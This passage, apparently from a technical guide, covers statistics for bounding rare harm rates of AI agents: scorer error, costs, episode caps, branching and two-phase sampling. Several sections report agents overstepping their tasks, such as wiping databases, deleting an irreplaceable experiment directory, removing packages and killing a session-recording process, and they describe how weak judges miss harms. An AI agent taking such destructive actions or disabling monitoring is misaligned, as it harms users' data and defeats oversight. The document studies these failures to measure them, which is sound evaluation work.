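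Resampling, or bootstrapping, draws 100 scenarios with replacement from the 100 tested, keeps all the runs of each, recalculates the rate and repeats this thousands of times. The method is weak for rare harm because it can only reuse scenarios already in the sample. If none of them showed harm, every resample has a rate of zero and the interval has no width.

These failures would be common in the concentrated pool, where 1% of scenarios cause harm in half of their runs. In 37% of evaluations, a random sample of 100 scenarios includes none of these, and both methods then give an upper limit of zero, although the true rate is 0.5%. Their 95% limits would be at or above the true rate in only about 63% of evaluations.

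Intervals can be unreliable when the data come from few groups, even if harm or failure is common. When Qiu drew 100 math problems from ten templates, the bootstrap interval contained the true score 85% of the time. This fell to 53% for 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories, and to zero with a single repository. Widening the simple interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data gave coverage between 93% and 98% for the concentrated designs. A test for rare harm can have the same problem even with hundreds of scenarios, because only the one or two harmful ones provide information about how harm varies.

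The beta-binomial model avoids zero-width intervals. In simulations of clustered questions by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian version of it gave intervals that contained the true value as often as intended at every sample size, though it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same model. Some evidence also supports the shape it assumes. Zhou and colleagues fitted beta distributions to repeated coding tests of 16 models, and the curves concentrated near 0 and 1, much like the results of the 15 rebuilt incidents.

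With one harmful scenario, however, the model's answer depends mostly on the assumed ρ. If the evaluator initially treats all average rates as equally likely, the upper limit in the example is 0.5% for a ρ of 0.2, 1.2% for 0.5 and 3.3% for 0.9. Bowyer and colleagues let the model estimate ρ from a starting assumption with a median of about 0.59. That is reasonable for agents, but with so little data the starting assumption still strongly affects the result. An evaluator who uses this model should repeat the calculation with several starting assumptions.

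The fifth row uses a method from survey statistics. Korn and Graubard's *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* adapts the exact binomial interval to surveys with few positive cases by replacing the actual sample size with an effective one estimated from the data. In the example, the effective sample is about 199 runs with one harmful, which gives a bound of 2.4%. This bound is sensible if undiscovered hazards resemble the one already found. If they could cause harm on every run, only the bound in the last row is safe. It is the exact limit for one harmful scenario out of 100 and assumes nothing about ρ. When the scenarios are separate random draws, an evaluator can always report it next to a model-based bound.

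### False alarms and missed harms

All of these bounds assume correct scoring. Let sensitivity be the share of harmful runs that the scorer flags, and let the false-alarm rate be the share of harmless runs that it flags. The expected rate of flagged runs is then

flagged rate = sensitivity × μ + false-alarm rate × (1 − μ)

If the true rate is 0.1% and the scorer catches every harm but has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it will flag about 18 of 3,000 runs, and 15 of those will be harmless. The flagged rate is 0.6%, six times the true rate. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half the flags wrong, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows for language models that label online content.

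The evaluator can solve the equation for μ, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

μ = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

When harm is rare, correcting for the scorer's false alarms means subtracting two small numbers of similar size. If the evaluator checks the scorer on 1,000 runs known to be harmless and it flags five, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anything from 0.16% to 1.16%. The corrected harm rate would then lie between −0.56% and 0.44%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates for one data set fell below zero because the false-alarm rate rested on only three labeled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the scorer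 barely distinguishes harmful runs from harmless ones.

When harm is rare, inspecting every flagged run is usually better. An evaluator can manage to read 18 transcripts and then count only the confirmed harms. Asking the same language-model judge to rate the runs again is a poor substitute. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item on one benchmark gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the judges tended to repeat their mistakes.

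Code that inspects files and database rows should make fewer false alarms, but it still needs testing. In Wang and colleagues' repeated runs, the code found harm in none of 600 runs of the harmless controls. Even if those runs were independent, this would only put the false-alarm rate below 0.5%, and that limit is five times a true harm rate of 0.1%.

Missed harms are more dangerous because they make the bound too low. If the scorer catches a known share of harms, the evaluator has to divide the bound by that share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions, and estimated that the judge caught about 20% of the kinds of failure that occurred. If a scorer caught 20% of harmful runs, 299 runs without a flag would give a bound of 5%, and a 1% bound would take about 1,500 runs. The evaluator can learn what share of harms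 the scorer catches only from runs whose true outcome is known. If the scorer can't detect a certain kind of harm, no number of runs will give a bound on that kind.

A broken scorer can also produce a perfect result. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that never ran but whose output looked like an ordinary score. A good safeguard is to test the scorer on some runs that are certain to be harmful, as Wang and colleagues did with a scripted reckless agent.

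### What to report

Kaur looked for this information in nine public documents about leading models. Only one result came with both the exact number of harms and the exact number of tests, and none came with a measure of clustering.

According to Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses to each prompt, so the share of responses that were harmful can't be calculated exactly. It was between 0.24% and 1.2% if each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses.

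A report on rare harm should therefore state:

- the number of scenarios (m), the number of families they come from, and the runs per scenario (k), including any runs left out because of errors;
- the number of harmful runs in each scenario that had any, as well as the total;
- the value of ρ, whether the evaluator estimated or assumed it, and the bound for ρ = 1;
- the method and confidence level, and whether the limit is one-sided;
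- how the evaluator scored harm, the scorer's known error rates, and how many flagged and unflagged runs a person checked;
- the population of scenarios to which the bound applies, and how the evaluator drew the sample.

If scoring is uncertain, it helps to report more than one rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports the violations confirmed by code as a minimum. It then gives the total including those flagged by a language-model judge, and a third figure corrected for the judge's errors. It is also useful to give an upper bound with each zero, as *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) does. A zero in its tables means that the event didn't occur in the sample.

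The evaluator should also decide before the first run what rate the test must be able to detect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) preregistered the lowest frequency at which its audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehavior. Setting the target first prevents an evaluator from choosing one after seeing what the results can meet.

The population needs the most careful wording. Kaur points out that a harm-free test on one set of prompts gives no bound for a different set unless something connects the two. For example, if all 100 scenarios contained a hazard, the 3% bound would apply only to sessions with hazards of that kind, not to ordinary use.

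A full statement of the bound might read: "We saw no harm in 3,000 runs, 30 in each of 100 unrelated scenarios drawn at random from recorded coding sessions. With 95% confidence, the average harm rate in such sessions is below 3.0%, or below 1.5% if ρ is 0.5, a value we assumed based on tests of other agents. We used code to check every run for deleted or overwritten files, and we did not test for other harms."

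## Long episodes and the price of detecting rates below one percent

Showing that the rate of harm is below 1% takes about 300 harm-free runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Both are affordable when a run costs a few cents, but the lower bound may be too expensive when each run takes half an hour and costs several dollars. Evaluators can save money by shortening episodes or reusing parts of them, but most of these methods change what the test measures.

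### What one run costs

Tokens usually account for most of the cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per run.

The cost of a run depends heavily on the task and the model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the June 2026 cost of running three leading models once through several benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified cost between $1.43 and $1.87 per task, depending on the model. Commit0, another software benchmark, cost $1.19 per task with the cheapest model and $12.48 with the most expensive.

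*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest recent costs per episode. Its agents watch a video of a robot or a person handling objects and then write a simulation that reproduces it. An episode cost $14.03 on average with Claude Fable 5.1, $13.83 with Claude Opus 5, $6.40 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.23 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For Claude Opus 5, the median was $10.03 and the most expensive episode cost $61.07, so an evaluator who budgets from the median will run out of money early.

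Long runs are expensive partly because the model normally receives the whole transcript again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-step run processes 210,000 tokens and a 200-step run processes 20.1 million, nearly 100 times as many. Costs rise less steeply than token counts because providers charge less for cached text, and some agents summarize their earlier work.

Machines and scoring can also cost a lot. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, reports that each attempt at MLE-Bench, where agents enter data-science competitions, occupies a graphics processor (GPU) for 24 hours. At $1.50 an hour, the GPU costs $36, about half the total cost of an attempt. In PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, a run with OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 in model fees. Grading it costs $66 with a small judge model and about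 $830 with o1 as the judge. Scoring was much cheaper for Tang and colleagues, who needed 7 to 10 GPU-minutes per episode, or about 25 cents at a similar hourly rate.

### What a bound costs

The table multiplies these costs by the number of independent, harm-free runs needed for a 95% upper bound on the harm rate, which is 299 runs for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. It excludes the cost of building scenarios and most scoring costs.

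| Agent and test | Cost per run | Bound of 1% | Bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rebuilt incidents | $0.036 | $11 | $110 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, video simulations | $0.23 | $70 | $690 |
| Average over nine models and nine benchmarks | $1.84 | $550 | $5,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, video simulations | $6.40 | $1,900 | $19,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, video simulations | $14 | $4,200 | $42,000 |
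| o1, PaperBench | $400 | $120,000 | $1.2 million |

If one of the runs is harmful, it takes 473 runs to bound the rate below 1%, which costs about $6,600 at $14 per run. Building new scenarios adds to that cost. At the $2.28 that Wang and colleagues spent on each rebuilt incident, 299 scenarios would cost about $680 and 2,995 would cost about $6,800. A scenario that takes an agent half an hour probably costs more to build.

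Clustering can easily double the cost. At $14 per episode, the evaluator should run each scenario only once, but the scenarios may still come in families of related scenarios. With three scenarios per family and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the 1% bound costs about $8,400 and the 0.1% bound $84,000. Running unrelated scenarios twice each has a similar effect. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.76, the design effect is 1.76 and the bounds cost about $7,400 and $74,000.

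Some of the money also goes to runs that break. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports environmental errors in about 40% of runs on two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues used. If such errors made the runs unusable, an evaluator would have to start about 500 runs to get 299 usable ones. Discarding broken runs can also hide harm, because the agent may have caused the break. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe one agent that deleted its environment's installed packages and another that killed the process recording its session.

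Running episodes in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the model fees. An episode with Claude Fable 5.1 took 37.5 minutes on average, so 2,995 of them would take 78 days to run one after another. Kapoor and colleagues wrote software that runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which reduced their evaluations from weeks to hours.

### Why smaller benchmarks don't help

Researchers have shrunk benchmarks without changing model rankings much. The survey of evaluation costs reports that HELM, a large set of language-model tests, gave nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation. Another method replaces the 14,000 questions of the MMLU exam with 100 and predicts the full score to within about 2%.

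The savings are smaller for agents. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), testing one agent on eight benchmarks cost a median of about $800. According to the survey, keeping only tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70% shrinks such tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and preserves the ranking of agents.

Filtering out tasks that almost every agent solves, or almost none does, works because those tasks do little to show which agent is better. But when harm is rare, almost every agent passes almost every scenario. The same filter would discard a scenario in which 2% of past runs were harmful, along with every scenario whose hazard nobody has yet seen cause harm. The remaining scenarios would all contain well-known hazards, so even a perfect result on them would not measure the average rate of harm in ordinary use.

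Filtering by task success is no safer, because an agent can do harm on a task it finds easy. One agent studied by Rahman and colleagues ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, even though the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

Even a random subset gives a weaker bound, because it contains fewer scenarios. An error of two percentage points hardly matters for an exam score of 70%, but it is 20 times a harm rate of 0.1%.

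### How the chance of harm grows with length

Suppose every step of an episode has the same small chance h of causing harm, provided that no earlier step has. The chance that an episode of T steps ends with harm done is

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is one in 10,000, the chance grows as follows:

| Steps (T) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
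| 50,000 | 99.3% |

When hT is well below 1, the chance that an episode contains harm is close to hT, so doubling the episode's length almost doubles that chance. The growth levels off as hT increases because each episode counts only once, and most very long episodes already contain harm.

A bound therefore applies only to episodes of about the length tested. If harm occurs in less than 1% of 50-step episodes and the risk per step is constant, it could still occur in up to 9.6% of 500-step episodes.

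If the risk per step were constant, an evaluator could also save money by testing short tasks and calculating the risk of long ones from the formula. Ten thousand harm-free steps would give the same information about h whether they came from 100 episodes or 1,000, and short episodes cost less per step because their transcripts stay short.

### Why the risk is uneven

In real episodes, each step has its own risk h_t, and the formula becomes

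P(harm) = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_T)

Most of these risks are close to zero, because an agent reading a file or searching a directory can't destroy much. In the rebuilt Replit case, the danger comes when the agent runs the project's tests, and in the full-disk case it came when the agent needed space. Rahman and colleagues found that many unsafe actions happened late in long runs, when agents cleared files or freed resources to keep going. A hundred short episodes may never reach such a point, even if they contain more steps in total than ten long ones.

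Mistakes also tend to follow one another. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this gap may reflect differences between runs, since an agent struggling with a hard task will make many mistakes even if none causes the next.

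The clustering affects the calculation in either case. The software figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong overall. If those mistakes were independent, 75% of 28-step runs would contain at least one. If each step depends on the one before, as in the measured rates, only 57% do. These were mistakes of every kind, and few were destructive, but an evaluator who assumes constant, independent risk for harmful steps could similarly overestimate the share of runs that contain one.

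### Capping the number of steps

The simplest way to save money is to stop every episode after a fixed number of steps or dollars. If the risk were the same at every step, stopping 200-step episodes at step 100 would still catch about half of the harm. If all the risk came from one decision at step 150, stopping at step 100 would catch none of it.

Capping the tokens an agent can use in each episode can hide much of what it is able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents different token budgets on the same tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with less than 30 million. Caps cut off the longest tasks first. AISI measured success rather than harm, and some harms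 can occur early in a task, but a cap hides any that would occur after the cutoff, such as mishandling a database migration late in the task.

Tang and colleagues limited each episode to $60 and three hours, and their longest episode took 164 minutes. A $10 limit would have interrupted about half of the Claude Opus 5 episodes.

If a cap on episode length is unavoidable, the evaluator can let a random subset of episodes continue to the end. Suppose 1,000 episodes run to step 100, a random 200 of them continue to the end, and none does harm. The evaluator can then bound the harm rate at 0.3% for the first 100 steps, but only at 1.5% for the steps after that. If every episode stops at the cap, the result applies only to harm before the cap.

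### Stopping once the outcome looks certain

An evaluator can also stop an episode early when its outcome seems clear. EarlyEval, a system built by Shi and colleagues, learns from past runs to predict whether an agent will solve its task. One classifier looks for signs of success and another for signs of failure, such as repeating the same edit after the same error message. When either is confident enough, the system stops the run and records the prediction as the result.

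On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs, and 95% of its predictions were correct. This saved 26% of the steps and about a third of the input tokens, and changed an agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. Across the three benchmarks tested, it saved 13% to 26% of steps, and 89% to 97% of its predictions were correct.

Accepting an error of 1.1 points is a reasonable trade when comparing agents that solve half or three quarters of their tasks, but for rare harm that error could be larger than the whole rate. Accuracy is also a poor measure, since a classifier that always predicted "no harm" would be right 99.5% of the time at a harm rate of 0.5%.

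A more serious problem is that harm can come after success becomes predictable. Shi and colleagues describe a 45-step run in which the agent made the correct fix at step 23 and spent the rest of the time testing. They suggest that stopping at step 23 would give the same result at about half the cost. In the rebuilt Replit case, an agent wipes the database when it tests its fix, so stopping after the fix would end the episode just before the harm.

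Stopping an episode after confirmed, irreversible harm doesn't bias a yes-or-no score, but it saves very little when 99% of episodes end without harm. Even if early stopping could safely cut costs by a third, establishing a 0.1% bound would still cost about $28,000 at $14 per full episode.

### Branching from a saved state

If the evaluator knows where the risky decision comes in an episode, they can save the agent's transcript and the state of its environment shortly before that decision. They can then continue from the saved point several times without repeating the earlier steps.

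In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) tested customer-service agents by branching from finished conversations. A language model picks a point where a different reply from the customer might change what the agent does. It writes three alternative replies, and the system continues the conversation from the one least similar to the original. On a set of airline tasks, six full conversations per task used 1.1 million tokens and revealed failures in 40 tasks. Two full conversations and four branches per task used 1.0 million tokens and revealed failures in 43.

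The method is useful for finding failures, but the share of branches that fail doesn't estimate how often failures occur in use, because Nakash and colleagues choose the branching points and replies to change the agent's behavior. To estimate a rate, the evaluator has to leave the agent's situation unchanged and let the continuation vary by chance. Each branch needs a new random seed, since restoring the old one could reproduce the original run.

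Branches with the same beginning are also correlated. If the agent has already decided that a directory is disposable, every branch inherits that belief. Suppose an evaluator tests m scenarios, runs n separate beginnings in each and continues every beginning v times. The variance of the estimated rate is then

Var(estimated rate) = σ_b²/m + σ_n²/(mn) + σ_v²/(mnv)

Here σ_b² is the variance between scenarios, as before. The variance between runs of the same scenario now has two parts, σ_n² from what happens before the saved state and σ_v² from what happens after it. More branches reduce only the last term. With one beginning per scenario, the design effect is 1 + (v − 1)ρ_v, where ρ_v is the correlation between two branches of the same beginning. ρ_v can't be lower than ρ, because the branches share a beginning as well as a scenario.

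Suppose an episode costs $14 and the risky decision comes after the first $12.60. Ten branches from one beginning cost $26.60, while ten full episodes cost $140. The same $26.60 would pay for 1.9 full episodes in separate scenarios. The ten branches are worth only 1.1 independent runs if ρ_v is 0.9, but 3.6 if it is 0.2. The formula for the best number of runs per scenario still applies, with the cost of the beginning replacing the scenario cost. It gives one branch at a ρ_v of 0.9, three at 0.5 and six at 0.2.

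The evidence so far suggests high values, since few of the harms that Wang and colleagues replayed from the first harmful step were rare slips. Branching is therefore better for measuring the risk of a particular decision than for estimating an average rate efficiently.

Branching from a risky decision also leaves out any harm that happens elsewhere. If 10% of full episodes reach the decision and 20% of branches from it end in harm, that decision contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% to the harm rate. The evaluator still needs full episodes to estimate the 10% and to find dangerous points that nobody thought to branch from.

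### Finding harm in long transcripts

After running a long episode, an evaluator still has to find out whether the agent did harm, and checking the agent's final product isn't enough. *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of agents that work in a user's workspace, recorded 4,461 unsafe runs, of which 818 (18%) left no evidence in the delivered result.

Simple text searches can miss most unsafe actions. Rahman and colleagues ran a language-model judge over their 2,518 runs, and it flagged 65 unsafe actions, including 19 overwritten files, 17 data deletions and 13 destroyed databases. It classified all 65 as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. A search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of them. Human annotators had marked more than half of the steps involved as correct, because they were looking for mistakes that could make the task fail.

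The audit also roughly indicates how rare such harm is on ordinary benchmarks. Depending on the judge, 3 to 14 of the runs scored as solved contained an irreversible, destructive action. The paper's other figures imply about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate was between 0.3% and 1.2%. Running more episodes would not narrow that range, because it comes from the choice of judge.

Judges also locate mistakes less precisely in long runs. GPT-5.5 identified the exact step of the first mistake in 63% of the failed science runs, which averaged about ten steps, but in only 22% of the much longer failed software runs. Deciding whether a software run had failed was easier, yet Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures. GPT-5.5 caught 82%, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. If a judge caught only 32% of harmful runs, an upper bound of 1% on the harm rate would require 944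 runs without a flag, which would cost about $13,200 at $14 each.

Reading transcripts costs more as episodes get longer. The cost survey lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens, so using it to read 115,000 tokens once costs $1.73, almost as much as the average run in the study by Kapoor and colleagues. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, listed at $0.10 per million, the same reading costs about one cent. A person paid $60 an hour who needs half an hour per transcript costs $30 per transcript, more than twice as much as a $14 episode.

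Code that checks files and databases avoids this cost, but it finds only the kinds of harm its author expected. Reading a sample of transcripts can catch other harms, but it gives only a loose bound on their rate. If the code flags none of 299 episodes and a careful reader finds no harm in a random 60 of them, the upper bound on the rate of harms that the code can't detect is 4.9%. To bring that bound below 1%, a person or model has to read all 299 and find no harm.

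### A plan for $10,000

Suppose an evaluator has $10,000 to test an agent that costs $14 per episode. Each new scenario costs $2.28 to build, and a judge model reads each transcript for about $1.70, so one scenario with one run costs about $18. The evaluator sets aside $1,000 to test the scoring on runs known to be harmful and to have a person check every flagged run. The remaining $9,000 pays for one run of each of 500 scenarios drawn independently from the kind of work the agent will do.

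If no run is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the average harm rate is 0.6%. With one harmful run it is 0.95%, and with two it is about 1.3%. The evaluator can therefore show that the rate is below 1% only if at most one run does harm. How likely that is depends on the true rate:

| True harm rate | Chance of seeing no harm | Chance of at most one harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 29% |
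| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 99.9% |

The plan works well for an agent with a true rate of 0.1%, which would pass 91% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would usually fail to get a bound below 1%, even though its rate is below 1%. The plan can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, since the most likely result in both cases is no harm.

The 0.6% bound also assumes that the scenarios are unrelated and that the scoring catches every harm. If the 500 scenarios came from 100 families of five, the bound would be 1.8% with a correlation of 0.5 within families, and 3.0% if all five scenarios in a family always gave the same result. If the scoring caught only 80% of harms, the original bound would rise to 0.75%. If each scenario were run five times, the budget would cover only 111 scenarios, and the bound that holds for any pattern of harm would be 2.7%.

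At the same prices, a 0.1% bound would cost about $54,000. To reach it with $10,000, the evaluator would have to build, run and score each scenario for no more than $3.34, or use a method such as importance sampling, which makes rare failures more common in the test and then adjusts the estimate to account for this.

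## Screening widely, then repeating where harm is likely

If one of the 500 runs in the $10,000 plan ends with a wiped database, the evaluator will want to run that scenario again and look for others like it. The plans so far didn't allow for this because they were two-stage samples, which fix the number of scenarios and the number of runs in each before testing starts. In a two-phase design, the evaluator uses the results of a first pass over many scenarios to decide where to add runs. This is a good way to study dangerous scenarios, but it makes the raw totals misleading and often improves the estimate of the average harm rate less than testing new scenarios would.

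### The two-phase procedure

Medical surveys often work this way. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) describes a survey of neurological disorders in a rural US county that began with a questionnaire in people's homes. A neurologist then examined those whose answers suggested a disorder. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (Harada and Taguri, 2025) gives the example of EPIC, a European cancer study with more than 500,000 participants. All gave baseline information, but researchers run the expensive laboratory tests only on people who became ill and on a random subset of participants.

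For an AI agent, the procedure is:

1. Draw m scenarios at random from the pool and run each one once, or a few times.
2. Sort the scenarios into groups by what happened and by how risky they look.
3. Rerun a random share of each group. Fix the shares beforehand, and keep every share above zero.
4. Calculate each group's harm rate from the new runs alone, and weight it by the group's share of the first pass.

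If m_g scenarios fall into group g and q_g is the harm rate in that group's new runs, the estimate of the average harm rate is

μ = (m_1/m)q_1 + (m_2/m)q_2 + …

This estimate is unbiased however the evaluator sorts the scenarios, as long as all the scenarios rerun within a group get the same number of new runs. Poor sorting only makes the estimate less precise.

q_g must exclude the first runs because they determined the groups. Suppose the agent did harm in its first run on each of five scenarios, and each scenario has a harm probability of 50%. If the evaluator reruns each scenario twice, about five of the ten new runs will be harmful, which gives the right rate. Including the first runs would give about ten harmful runs out of 15, or 67%.

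### The pooling error

In the concentrated pool, where 1% of scenarios lead to harm half the time, a first pass of 1,000 scenarios includes about ten hazardous ones, and about five of these lead to harm on their single run. An evaluator who reruns those five 20 times each will see about 50 more harmful runs. Dividing all the harmful runs by all the runs gives 55/1,100, or 5%, ten times the true rate of 0.5%. Alonzo and Pepe (2003) warn in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* that naive estimates from two-phase medical studies can be biased in this way and that reweighting avoids the problem.

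Weighting doesn't help if the evaluator assumes that the other 995 scenarios are safe. The five that did harm contribute 0.005 × 50% = 0.25%, which is half of the true rate. The other half comes from about five hazardous scenarios whose first run happened to cause no harm. In general, the scenarios that did harm on their first run account for a fraction r of all harm, where r is the recurrence probability. In the diffuse pool, that fraction is only 1%.

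Rerunning only a small sample of the apparently safe scenarios isn't enough either, because the estimate is right on average but poor almost every time. If the evaluator picks 50 of the 995 and reruns each once, there is an 88% chance of seeing no harm, which gives an estimate of about 0.25%. If the agent causes harm in one of the 50, the estimate rises to about 2.2%.

The first pass alone gives an unbiased estimate of 5/1,000, with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. If it consisted of complete runs with reliable scoring, the evaluator should normally keep that estimate and use the follow-up runs to find out which scenarios are dangerous and how dangerous they are. The weighted formula is needed when the first pass measured a proxy that is easier to measure than harm itself, such as the verdict of an unreliable judge or the behavior of a different model.

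### Neyman allocation

The standard rule for dividing follow-up runs among groups is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It extends the earlier square-root rule for single scenarios to groups of different sizes. With costs included, the number of runs in group g is proportional to

m_g × √[q_g(1 − q_g)/c_g]

where c_g is the cost of one run in that group. Larger groups therefore get more runs, as do groups with more variable outcomes or cheaper runs. The evaluator has to guess q_g beforehand, and a bad guess costs precision without introducing bias.

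With 1,000 follow-up runs of equal cost, the rule gives about 48 to the five scenarios where harm occurred and 952 to the other 995. Each of the five gets about ten runs, and nearly all of the others get one. *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests* recommends a similar split for measuring the share of cases a medical test catches. If the test catches 70% of cases and clears 99% of healthy people, about 94% of the follow-up examinations go to people who tested negative.

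An evaluator who wants to understand or repair known failures should do the opposite and rerun mostly the harmful scenarios.

Neyman allocation is often only slightly more precise than sampling everyone at the same rate. Kalton and Anderson calculated the gain in precision for a condition that affects 5% of a population.

| Size of the high-risk group | Share of the group with the condition | Share of all cases in the group | Variance relative to equal sampling |
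|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the population | 10% | 50% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 40% | 80% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.10 |

Even when the high-risk group contains half of all cases, the variance falls by only 6% to 15%. A large reduction requires a group that contains nearly all cases.

Kalton and Anderson warn that when the low-risk group is large, even a small proportion of missed cases can be a sizeable part of the rare population, which is a reason not to skip the group altogether. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) study whether a person and an AI agent do better together than either does alone, which requires expensive reruns of tasks without one of the two. Their rule guarantees some coverage by giving every task a minimum chance of a rerun. Above that minimum, the chance is higher when the task's outcome is hard to predict and lower when the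 rerun is expensive.

Their estimator can also be adapted to harm rates. Let f_i be the predicted harm probability of scenario i and π_i its chance of a follow-up. R_i is 1 if the follow-up happens and 0 otherwise, and y_i is 1 if that run does harm and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate is the average over all m scenarios of

f_i + (R_i/π_i)(y_i − f_i)

A scenario with a 20% chance of a follow-up counts five times when it gets one, because it also represents four similar scenarios that didn't. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the evaluator finalizes them before the follow-up runs.

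### Using a cheaper first pass

Kalton and Anderson cite two rules from the statistician W. Edwards Deming for when screening is worthwhile. The follow-up measurement should cost at least six times as much as the screening, and preferably 40 times or more. The condition being studied should also be less than a quarter as common among people who screen negative as in the whole population.

Screening with one ordinary run of each scenario fails both tests in the concentrated pool. A first run uses as much of the budget as a follow-up run, and about 0.5% of the scenarios that show no harm in their first run are still hazardous, down from 1% in the whole pool. Running each scenario three times would reduce this to about 0.13%, but the first pass would use three times as much of the budget.

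An evaluator could instead screen with a cheaper model. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, running GPT-5.6-luna cost about 1/87 as much as running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which easily satisfies the cost rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, similarly group test questions by how much the meaning of other models' answers varies, then apply an approximate version of Neyman's rule. This saved 22.9% of the budget on average. They weren't studying rare harm, where a screen can miss almost everything that matters. Screening with GPT-5.6-luna, for example, would have put the rebuilt Replit case in the low-risk group, because that model never wiped the records there, although other models often did.

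If the screen is weak and only moderately cheaper, it is better to use the accurate measurement from the start. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) compared designs under a fixed budget. When the screen was right 80% of the time and the perfect test cost five times as much, giving everyone the perfect test was more precise than a two-phase design for conditions affecting between 10% and 50% of people.

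### Predicting hidden failures

Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether the results of a first pass can predict which apparently safe prompts will fail later. They took the AIR-BENCH prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in five responses and ranked them with a model built from many small decision trees. They trained the model on the wording of the prompts and the first five responses to each. The training data used to score a prompt excluded results for any prompt with the same intent. The separate run of 150 responses per prompt showed which prompts could fail.

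| Follow-up of the top-ranked tenth | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts selected | 493 | 561 |
| Selected prompts that later failed | 201 (40.8%) | 40 (7.1%) |
| Failure rate among all apparently safe prompts | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share of all hidden failures found | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| Share found by similarity to known failures | 24.1% | 16.8% |

A random tenth of the prompts would have found 10% of the hidden failures, so the ranking helped. But it did little better than a simple method that ranks each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. Choosing the longest prompts found 16.4% of the hidden failures for Gemma but did worse than chance for Qwen. An evaluator can reasonably start with similarity to known failures and skip the more complicated model.

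About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth, so a low score is poor evidence that a prompt is safe. The ranking would also hardly improve an estimate of the average rate. If a tenth of the scenarios accounted for 25.4% of all harm, Neyman allocation would reduce the variance by about 4% compared with equal sampling. The variance would halve only if that tenth accounted for 80% of the harm.

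The researchers tested only chat prompts. Predictions based on wording may work less well for agents, because the danger often comes from the environment. In the rebuilt Replit case, for example, a request to fix a bug might not mention which database the tests use. A useful similarity measure would have to compare permissions, shared databases and backups as well as the text of the task.

### Near misses and warning signs

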